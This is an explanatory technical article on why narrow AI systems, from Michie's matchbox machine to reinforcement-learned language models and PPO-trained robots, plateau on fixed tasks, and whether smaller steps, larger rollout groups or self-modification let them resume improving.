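# Whether Narrow AI Systems Keep Improving Without Harder Challenges or Self-Modification

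## What counts as improvement, a harder challenge and self-modification?

A narrow AI system is one that people train and judge on a single task, such as playing Go, sorting numbers or solving competition mathematics. Such systems usually start out poor and improve with practice, sometimes until they outperform every person. It is less clear whether they can keep improving on problems that get no harder, or whether they might stall until someone supplies harder ones or they change the way they work.

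A program that has mastered noughts and crosses has reached a ceiling, the best score that the task allows. It never loses, but perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw, so more games cannot improve its results against a perfect opponent. A Go program that still loses to stronger players, and whose win rate has not changed for a month, is on a plateau, a stretch of training in which measured performance stops rising. It still has plenty of room to improve. More games of the same kind might raise its win rate, or it might need stronger opponents or a different way of learning.

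### The training loop

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, one of the first machines to learn a game, in this case noughts and crosses. MENACE was a stack of matchboxes, one for each of the 287 essentially distinct positions that the opening player can face. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and saw which bead rolled to the front. After a defeat, the operator removed the chosen bead from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. As a result, MENACE made losing moves less often and winning moves more often.

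Modern systems run the same loop of attempt, score and update. A neural network has weights instead of beads. These are the numbers that determine what it does with an input, and a learning rule adjusts them after each batch of attempts. Learning from scored attempts in this way is called reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the system is given the right answer to every example and adjusts its weights to come closer to it. The backgammon program Neurogammon, which won a computer tournament in 1989, learned that way. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built it and trained it on 400 games he had played against himself, using his own move in each position as the right answer.

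How much a learner can learn from a score depends on how well it usually does. Michie argued that a draw should be rewarded if the learner usually loses and punished if it usually wins, so he changed a computer simulation of MENACE to judge each result against the average of earlier ones. A common way of training language models on mathematics is similar. The model makes several complete attempts at one problem, known as rollouts, and a verifier (a program that checks answers) marks each one right or wrong. The learning rule then makes the better-than-average rollouts more likely. If all the rollouts get the same mark, the model learns almost nothing from comparing them, which is one reason training slows down.

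A system can also do well on its training problems by memorising them. Researchers therefore measure ability on held-out problems, which are not used in training.

### Four measures that can disagree

A claim that a system "improved" may refer to any of four measurements. The training score is the share of its training problems that the system solves, and the held-out score is the share it solves of other problems from the same task. Relative strength is its record against opponents, often measured on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The fourth measurement is the time or computation used per solved problem. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) allows for this last measurement in its definition of machine learning, which covers information that becomes more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver.

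Suppose a Go program trains for four weeks on 100 puzzles. Each week its makers also test it on 100 held-out puzzles and in 100 games against a rival program that is also training. The program spends 20 seconds on each puzzle for the first three weeks and needs only 5 seconds in the fourth.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles solved | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
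| Held-out puzzles solved | 40 | 55 | 63 | 63 |
| Games won against the rival | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Seconds per solved held-out puzzle | 50 | 36 | 32 | 8 |

Learning ended in week 2 by the training score and in week 3 by the held-out score. Judged by its games, the program seems never to have learned anything, because its rival improved at the same pace. Yet its cost fell most in the final week.

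Real systems also show such splits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six held-out mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4% between step 100 and step 1,540. When they trained on 1,209 problems, the opposite happened. Training accuracy had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps, while held-out scores had not improved significantly since step 1,000. However, for some of the single problems they tried, most of the gain may have come from the model learning to put answers into the right format.

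The right measure of improvement depends on what the system is for. Held-out scores are the usual standard, but the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on the one problem its users want solved. Its goal is to find a single exceptional solution, so it doesn't matter whether the model then does better on other problems.

### Harder for whom?

A harder challenge is a training problem that the current system solves less often than the ones it has been training on. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, put the underlying idea in a formula. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the system, at point $t$ in its training, solves problem $x$ on one attempt. The difficulty of the problem is then

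$$d_t(x) = 1 - p_t(x).$$

In practice, researchers estimate a problem's difficulty from repeated attempts. A system that solves a problem on 8 of 32 attempts has an estimated success rate of 0.25, so the difficulty is 0.75. If training raises the count to 24, the difficulty falls to 0.25, even though the problem is the same. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through one training run and found that the difficulty of individual problems shifted considerably, sometimes back and forth.

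Swapping the learner has a similar effect. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120b tried 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano had not solved on every attempt, and 32.3% of them moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". The length limit on each attempt also matters, because a model that reaches it before finishing fails even if it could have solved the problem with a higher limit. Difficulty therefore depends on the problem, the learner and the length limit.

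So a fixed set of problems tends to get easier as the learner improves, and a harder challenge need not be a new problem. A trainer can also raise the challenge by saving the least-solved problems in an old collection for last.

Harder challenges can come from people, from an opponent or from the system itself. People can write new tasks by hand, but Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, point out that this takes a lot of work and that the hardest task available limits what the learner can reach. An opponent raises the challenge by improving, because each better strategy gives the other side a new problem to solve. In self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the learner, this happens without any change to the rules of the game. A system can also help create its own challenges. In the method from *Question Begets Question*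 (2026), a model tries each competition problem 16 times, and the problems it gets right 8 to 15 times become seeds for new ones.

### Levels of self-modification

Every learning system changes itself in some sense, so the term needs a boundary. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, draw one with the example of a robot that learns to grasp. If the robot adjusts its grip after failed attempts, its skill changes. Suppose that it also detects a shortage of experience with slipping objects, revises how it collects experience, and keeps the revision for later training. Then the process that produces the skill has changed as well. Han and colleagues call whatever holds the skill the learner, $x$, and whatever produces the updates the improver, $\varphi$:

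$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

The equation for $x$ describes learning. In round $t$, the improver uses the new experience $D_t$ to update the learner through the operation $U$. The equation for $\varphi$ describes a revision $R$ of the improver itself. Ordinary training leaves the improver unchanged, so $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$.

Weight updates by a fixed learning rule therefore do not count as self-modification, however much skill they add. The best-known case is Go programs that became superhuman through self-play. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that their learning algorithms stayed fixed and human-designed. The training method in *Harness-S* (2026) does not count either, since it updates a model's weights and chooses which experience to learn from but leaves the optimiser and verifier unchanged. Many researchers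 use broader definitions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) counts any automated, repeating loop in which a model builds on its earlier outputs, even if the verifier is external. Much of what it calls self-improvement is ordinary training by the definition above.

An agent that edits its own scaffold, for example by rewriting its prompts or adding a tool, has modified itself even if its weights stay frozen. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes the scaffold, or harness, as everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise separates scaffold updates from model updates. Some systems use both, such as the one in *SIA* (2026), which edits its scaffold until the edits converge and then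 updates the weights.

At a deeper level, the system changes its learning rule, which determines how experience turns into new weights. It could do this by rewriting the training algorithm, for instance. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) mentions a benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, that tests whether agents can change training algorithms so that later runs inherit the improvement.

A deeper form of self-modification changes the procedure that proposes the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own code but cannot alter the handwritten step that uses its past results to produce the instruction for the next change. Zhang and colleagues built hyperagents to remove this restriction, combining the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes into one program in which both parts can be edited. Their experiments still kept the underlying model frozen, and the main ones also fixed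 the rule for choosing which version to build on.

A modification can also be useless. To test whether a revised improver is better, Han and colleagues would start the old and new improvers from identical learners, give them equal resources and compare the results on independent tests. A higher score after an edit is weaker evidence, because the system may have improved through ordinary learning in the meantime.

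Outside redesign is a change that human engineers make to the learner, such as a new architecture, training setting or search method. Michie's switch to judging results against an average is an example, since the game stayed the same and the program played no part in the change. By contrast, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version from then on. The distinction matters for any narrow system with a long record of progress, because its learning curve may include gains from years of work by its engineers.

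### Three versions of the claim

A task is fixed when its rules, its mix of problems and its scoring do not change during training. The claim that a narrow system needs harder challenges or self-modification to keep improving has three versions, which differ in strength.

1. The strict claim: without either of them, no gain at all is possible on a fixed task.
2. The ceiling claim: gains occur, but they always stop short of the task's ceiling.
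3. The supply claim: gains without limit require an unlimited supply of new challenges.

Rosseau and colleagues come close to the strict claim when they write that "learning stops" once an agent has mastered its task, but they offer this as background and do not test it. The claim is plausible for a system that already has the maximum score, if the score is all that matters, though such a system could still become more efficient. It is plainly false for a beginner. In one set of Michie's simulations, the learner improved against an opponent that moved at random throughout and so never got better. The claim is only interesting for a system that has already stopped improving, and there the choice of measure matters a great deal. The one-problem experiment of Wang and colleagues is evidence against the claim if improvement is measured by held-out scores, but not if it is measured by the training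 score.

In the same simulations, neither of the two runs with that learner reached infallible play, but this may not support the ceiling claim. Michie wrote that the updates were almost certainly too strong, so the program jumped to conclusions that it never entirely shook off. If he was right, the learning rule was at fault, and harder opponents would not necessarily have fixed it. Flat curves generally need this kind of diagnosis. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes breakdowns, in which the learning signal has died, from runs that have already extracted most of what the model could do on the task.

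Improvement can also be limited by either the method or the highest score the task allows. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a classification by Roman Yampolskiy in which improvement within a fixed algorithmic framework inevitably brings diminishing returns. Those returns can still add up to a perfect score if the task is easy enough. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that for any frozen set of weights, there is a best result that scaffold edits can reach. This limit of the method may be far below the highest score the task allows, or equal to it.

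The supply claim can be true even if the other two are false. A program that reached perfect Go on unchanging practice would refute the ceiling claim but not the supply claim, because it could not improve any further. The supply claim matters most for families of tasks that can keep growing. It also gives only a necessary condition for improvement without limit. Rosseau and colleagues expect that competing agents could in theory drive each other to improve without bound, but only as far as the environment's space of strategies and the agents' capacity to learn allow. *Audit the Scaffold* adds that unbounded self-improvement would require changes to the weights or architecture, and an evaluation that changes along with the system. No finite experiment can confirm growth without limit, and *Hyperagents* does not claim it for its own system, which ran on fixed sets of tasks. Experiments can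 show how long a given supply of challenges kept a system improving, and what happened when that supply ran out.

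## Why does learning on a fixed set of problems slow down and stop?

A learning curve can go flat for three reasons. The system may already get the best score the task allows. Practice may no longer produce a learning signal, which is the information in a batch of experience about how the system should change. Or the signal may be there but the system fails to use it, perhaps because of a bad training setting or a numerical error.

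Whether a stalled system needs harder problems depends on why it stalled. Harder problems can restore a lost learning signal, but they cannot raise a perfect score or fix a numerical error.

### Nothing left to learn

The clearest ceilings come from solved games, for which someone has proved what perfect play achieves. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening until they reached stored positions, which happens soon because captures are compulsory and pieces leave the board quickly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007), the proof required evaluating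 only about 10<sup>14</sup> positions.

The proof contains an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. Like the perfect noughts-and-crosses program, a program that follows it cannot do better against a perfect opponent, even by rewriting its own code. It may still be able to improve against weaker ones. Schaeffer and colleagues needed to show only how to secure a draw, so the proof does not necessarily show how to win when an opponent blunders. Another program that also never loses but punishes mistakes better would score higher against club players.

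Results also become a poor measure of skill near the ceiling. IEEE Spectrum reports that Chinook, the checkers program Schaeffer began in 1989, defended its world title against the grandmaster Don Lafferty with one win, one loss and 18 draws. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues describe the Chinook of 1996 as much stronger than any human player.

Few tasks have a proven ceiling. The project that solved checkers ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years. Chess, which has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions, remains unsolved, so when a chess program levels off, its makers do not know exactly how far it is from perfect play. A set of mathematics problems with a correct answer key has a known ceiling of 100%, so a system stuck at 60% still has plenty to learn.

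### Nothing left to learn from

It is easiest to see how a signal disappears when the learning rule compares a language model's rollouts on the same problem. A widely used rule of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO computes its advantage as

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

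where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rule makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update.

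How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that one rollout is right, and assume that the rollouts are independent. A group of $N$ rollouts is then all right with probability $p^N$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case the group is mixed and therefore informative, so

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

For groups of 16, the formula gives these values:

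| Success rate $p$ | All right | All wrong | Informative | Rollouts per informative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 85.1% | 0% | 14.9% | 108 |
| 0.999 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% | 1,008 |

(The percentages are rounded, so 0% and 100% are not exact.)

Learning therefore slows down long before it stops. GRPO needs a mistake to compare with a success, and mistakes become rare as the model improves. Close to $p = 1$, the share of groups that are informative is roughly $N(1-p)$, so every tenfold cut in the error rate means that the next informative group takes about ten times as many rollouts to find. Larger groups do not help. With 128 rollouts at $p = 0.999$, about 12% of groups are informative, but each group uses eight times as many rollouts, so an informative group again takes about 1,000 rollouts.

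The average size of the update shrinks too. On raw rewards, the signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, according to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), so at $p = 0.99$ it is only 4% of its peak. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the signal proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 20% of its peak at the same $p$. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites experiments by Zhan and colleagues that are consistent with this. Models gained much less from questions they already solved at least 75% of the time than from questions of medium difficulty.

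Problems do not all need a success rate of exactly one half. The formula peaks there, but *PATS* (2026), which derives the peak, says it does not recommend that rate as a target for every task. The curve is also very flat near the top. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues calculate in *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) that even with only 8 rollouts, at least half of all groups are informative for success rates between about 0.08 and 0.92.

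Real rollouts are not fully independent either. Duncun and colleagues train models that search the web, and all the rollouts for one question may retrieve the same page. If that page is misleading, they tend to fail together. This correlation makes uniform groups more common than the formula predicts.

A training set's average score can obscure this problem. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50%, yet every group is uniform, so the model learns nothing from GRPO. Training on a fixed set tends to lead toward this state. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) describes how uniform groups become more frequent over a run, as the model comes to solve the easy problems on every attempt while still failing the hard ones on every attempt.

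Several teams have measured the share of uniform groups in their own training runs. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 28–45% of groups were uniform when models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics. The problem was not visible in loss curves or accuracy. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports 69% of 800 groups for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on school word problems. This was a single run with only 4 rollouts per group, and smaller groups are more often uniform. For groups of that size, the formula gives about the same share at a success rate of 0.91. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85% during training.

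It is harder to show how much these groups hold a model back. He and colleagues compared 245 training configurations and found that the share of uniform groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems will produce many all-wrong groups and a low final score even if the groups don't cause the low score. The same caution applies to the correlation of −0.86 that *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its rollouts failed.

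*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a more direct test, which restored the missing advantage artificially. It added made-up zero rewards to groups where every answer was right, so that the real rollouts were above average again. Every variant did worse than plain GRPO. The added zeros gave all the right answers the same push, whether their reasoning was sound or not, so they added no information.

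He et al. had more success with a similar idea, gaining 4–6 percentage points of accuracy by adding invented rewards to the averages of uniform groups. Their method also covers groups in which every answer is wrong, where it pushes the model away from those answers. This may be why the results differ, but neither experiment is conclusive.

An update can be large without improving the system's play. If MENACE, the matchbox machine, had always won, it would have kept receiving beads for moves it was already making.

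### Signal that the learner wastes

A system can also stall while many of its groups are still mixed. The best evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which kept the problems fixed and varied the learner. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the collection repeatedly. Each update in these runs used 48 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Every 100 updates, the team measured the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source.

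They first tested design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained for longer if a change proved stable. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They described the runs with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$r(C) = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

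Here $C$ is the computation spent so far and $r(C)$ is the held-out success rate. The curve starts at $r_0$ and approaches $A$, the fitted ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper.

For ScaleRL, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With an assumed starting rate of 0.30, the curve looks like this:

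| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Success rate | Gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,542 | 50% | 0.455 | n/a |
| 5,084 | 79% | 0.545 | 0.090 |
| 10,168 | 93% | 0.590 | 0.045 |
| 20,336 | 98% | 0.604 | 0.015 |

Each further doubling removes roughly three quarters of the remaining gap, so the curve never becomes completely flat, but in practice it soon looks flat. Three repeats of the same run gave values of $A$ that varied by up to 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The gain from the last doubling in the table is below 0.02.

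The fits were good enough to predict results later in training. For the 100,000-hour run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual success rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for language-model pre-training, predicted 1.0 from the same data. The choice of curve can therefore affect whether a method appears to be nearing its limit or heading for a perfect score.

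A similar curve describes agents that learn during a single long attempt, without changing their weights. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted a sigmoid to their average scores. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for the sigmoid, so the exact formula deserves little weight. The curve was smooth because it averaged many tasks. Scores on individual tasks sometimes stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, so a flat stretch on one task is weak evidence of a ceiling.

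In the study by Khatri and colleagues, one of the largest changes in the ceiling came from fixing a rounding problem. One set of processors generated the rollouts and another computed the updates, and because they ran different software, they assigned slightly different probabilities to the same text. The learning rule scales its updates by the ratio of these probabilities, so the errors distorted the updates. Doing the final calculation at higher precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 on the same problems, so the difficulty of the problems did not cause the lower plateau.

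Training also typically became unstable when the system cut off 10–15% of rollouts for exceeding the length limit, and performance fell without recovering on its own. Harder problems could make this worse if they require longer answers.

Other changes raised the ceiling even for the finished recipe, though most of them slowed down early progress:

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
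|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

A team that had compared these versions after 2,500 GPU-hours might have rejected longer rollouts and larger batches, because both start more slowly.

According to Khatri and colleagues, some choices mainly affected speed, including how the learning rule averages its errors and scales its advantages. Letting the rollout processors keep generating text while the others computed updates also helped, mostly by reducing idle time.

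The division between factors that affect the ceiling and factors that affect speed is blurry. In the early tests, changing the loss function, which turns advantages into weight updates, raised the ceiling by a large margin. When the team put the old loss function back into the finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved but learning slowed, with $B$ dropping from 2.01 to 1.77. The study's summary also lists the choice of training problems among the factors that mainly affect speed. Yet in one early test, permanently dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of rollouts raised the ceiling. This made the mix harder without adding any new problems.

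A fitted ceiling therefore depends on the method as well as the task. The mathematics problems had answer keys, so a score of 1.0 was possible, but the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the model's size, the length limit and even the rounding. Most of these changes were redesigns made from outside the system, and most did not involve harder problems. This is evidence that a plateau on a fixed task does not always call for a harder challenge, but not that a system can get past the plateau without outside help.

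The curve also does not show why a run flattened, because a lost signal and a badly configured learner can produce the same shape. Engineers have to check other measurements, such as the share of mixed groups and the share of rollouts cut off. Some apparent plateaus are only measurement noise. Verma's guide *What Broke & Why* describes a comparison whose ranking changed when he increased the test samples from 36 to 500. With 36 problems and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 8 percentage points, enough to hide months of slow progress.

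### Supervised learning on the same data

Supervised systems slow down for a related reason. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the push towards the right answer is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong ones. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the push is 0.1, and at 99.9% it is 0.001, so examples it has already learned well barely change it.

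More data helps, but some error usually remains. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, just as the best possible guesser is wrong one time in ten about a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Researchers have traditionally described the approach to this floor with a power law in the amount of training data, as ByteDance Seed note. In its simplest form it is

$$E(D) = E_\infty + \frac{k}{D^\beta},$$

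where $D$ is the amount of data, $E_\infty$ is the error that no amount of data removes, and $k$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the avoidable part of the error.

The formula assumes fresh data. The best-known study of repeated data, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023), found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped less and less, until they added practically nothing.

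Repetition works differently in reinforcement learning because the model generates new rollouts each time it returns to a problem. In the early tests by Khatri and colleagues, one pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours. At that pace, a 16,000 GPU-hour run makes about ten passes, and held-out scores on the ScaleRL curve are still rising after the fourth. Wang and colleagues took repetition further by training on one problem. A single problem can keep supplying new experience as long as the model's attempts at it still differ in ways that the learning rule can use.

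## Can a stalled system start improving again on the same problems?

The most direct test of the claim is to let a system stall, keep its problems the same and change something else. If the system then starts improving again, it did not need harder problems to get past that plateau. Researchers have run this test on simulated robots and a language model. Both resumed learning, but the robots gained far more.

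### Steps that are too large for the noise

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies plateaus in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round of training, the current policy (the network that chooses the actions) controls many copies of a simulation at once, called parallel environments. PPO records what happens, then goes through the recording several times and adjusts the network in small steps. Because the recording only shows how the old policy behaved, PPO keeps the new policy close to the old one. The next round starts with a fresh recording.

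Each recording is only a sample, so a change that looks good on it may be bad for the task. This hardly matters while the policy is weak, because the available improvements are large compared with the sampling noise. Once the policy is good, the remaining improvements are small. If each round still changes the policy a lot, the changes mostly follow the noise and overshoot, and the next round has to correct them.

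Beukman and colleagues compare this to a toy problem in which the learner has to bring a list of 50 numbers, $x$, as close to zero as possible. It minimises the sum of their squares, but it only sees a noisy version of the slope. With step size $\eta$ and noise $\xi_t$, each update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(2x_t + \xi_t).$$

The slope pulls the numbers towards zero and the noise scatters them. In this example the noise has a total variance of 9, and the two effects balance when the average squared distance from zero is

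$$\frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}.$$

With a step size of 0.9, the learner therefore ends up about 4.5 away from the solution, however long it continues. With a step size of 0.1, it ends up about 0.5 away. A step size of 0.003 would eventually bring it to about 0.08, but after 300 steps it has covered only 84% of the way from its starting point to the solution. The learner can also get to 0.5 by keeping the step size at 0.9 and averaging 81 noisy slopes before each step.

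To see whether PPO behaves the same way, the team generated 512 two-dimensional robot bodies, each of which had to reach a marked position. The score was the average success rate over all 512. They used a version of PPO that keeps the policy close to a running average of its earlier versions. The average age of those versions, counted in updates, controls the step size, because the policy can change less per round when the average is older.

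The robots reached a low plateau when the average age was 8. An average age of 256 worked well, but at 4,096 the robots learned too slowly to get far within a billion interactions. In the runs that had stalled, the policy was still changing a lot from round to round, as it would if it were jumping around a good solution. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the small steps within a round, did not make up for an average age of 8.

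Beukman and colleagues then raised the average age from 16 to 256 for robots that had stalled. Learning resumed immediately and eventually reached the same level as in runs that had used 256 from the start. When they lowered it from 256 to 16, performance fell to the lower plateau. The bodies and goals stayed the same throughout, so this plateau did not come from a lack of harder challenges. The network was also large enough to do better, since the same network improved after the average age was raised.

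The best step size depended on how long the team trained. Longer runs needed smaller steps, so short comparisons can mislead here too.

An older explanation for such plateaus is loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning as it trains. For example, some of its units may give the same output for every input and stop receiving useful updates. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a related problem, the primacy bias, in which an agent relies too heavily on its earliest experience. They countered it by regularly resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience. Lyle and colleagues later found that plasticity loss has several separate causes, so a single remedy may not be enough.

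Harder problems alone would not repair a network that has trouble learning anything new, but more variety may help prevent the damage. Beukman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McLean and colleagues in which training on more tasks reduced this loss of plasticity, though the study used no more than 50 tasks. Loss of plasticity is an unlikely cause of the stall in the 512-body experiment, because the network learned again as soon as its steps became smaller.

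Beukman and colleagues also tried their remedy in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with randomly generated tasks. The standard set-up, with 2,048 parallel environments, stopped improving after about five billion interactions and later got worse. With 1,048,576 environments on 128 graphics processors, performance kept rising up to a trillion interactions. Using more environments reduces noise by giving each round more data, and it also makes the policy change less per interaction collected.

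Kinetix is weaker evidence about unchanged problems because half of its training tasks came from a curriculum that favours tasks the agent solves about half the time. The challenges could therefore get harder as the agent improved. But the standard set-up used the same curriculum and still stalled. An agent with 8,192 environments also stalled when the team searched through many more tasks to find suitable ones. Harder challenges may have been necessary for the long rise in Kinetix, but they were not enough on their own.

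All these experiments used tasks with frequent feedback, where small changes in behaviour tend to produce small changes in the score. Beukman and colleagues leave open whether the same remedy works when rewards are rare. A robot that never reaches its first reward may need better exploration rather than smaller steps.

### More attempts at each problem

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried a related remedy on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had trained on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and reasoning puzzles, with 16 rollouts per problem, and had plateaued by 3,000 steps. The team continued training it in two separate runs, one with 16 rollouts and one with 512.

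According to the formula for informative groups, this should make a large difference on nearly solved problems. At a success rate of 0.99, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers rises from 15% to 99%. But each group takes 32 times as many rollouts, so mistakes are no more frequent per rollout.

In practice, the share of usable rollouts rose only from 41% to 62%. The model may have solved many of the problems almost every time or almost never. At a success rate of 0.9999, for example, even a group of 512 rollouts has only a 5% chance of containing a mistake.

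The scores changed as follows:

| Version | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled model | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 56 more hours | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 134 more hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 123 more hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 174 more hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

On mathematics, the model gained 1.34 points over its stalled score. Its new score was 0.95 points above the best score with 16 rollouts, but the lead was only 0.83 points at the most similar training times, 123 and 134 hours. Liu and colleagues also compared the two versions on more than 10,000 test results after about 140 hours and found a difference of 0.33 percentage points. This gap is very unlikely to come from chance differences between test problems, but the comparison does not show how much the result would vary if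 the team repeated the training. On some benchmarks, neither version improved consistently.

The model did start improving again on the same problems, but only slightly, and it is unclear why. Liu and colleagues point to the answers that were not sampled in a group. When the learning rule makes the sampled right answers more likely, other answers must become less likely because probabilities add up to one, and some of those other answers may also be right.

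Their analysis treats an answer as a single choice. If an answer has probability $p$ and the group has $N$ rollouts, its expected contribution to this side effect is proportional to

$$p^2(1-p)^N.$$

The factor $(1-p)^N$ is the probability that a right answer with probability $p$ does not appear in a group of $N$ rollouts. If $p$ is 1%, this is 85% with 16 rollouts and 0.6% with 512. The team also simulated a learner with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them right. Some right answers became less likely during training with small groups, but none did with very large groups.

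This may be what happened in the language model, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because other settings changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues used 128 problems per step instead of 512 and raised the learning rate. Each step also included 65,536 rollouts instead of 8,192, which probably made the updates less noisy. The gain may therefore have come from the mechanism that Beukman and colleagues found in PPO. The higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues got from larger batches also fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues did not test group sizes between 16 and 512. A rival experiment tried another possible remedy, giving the same stalled model new problems.

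### Gains after the training score has levelled off

In the one-problem experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model improved without a restart. When they used a geometry problem instead of the one about wind pressure on a sail, the model's accuracy on it also levelled off before step 100, but its average score on the held-out benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

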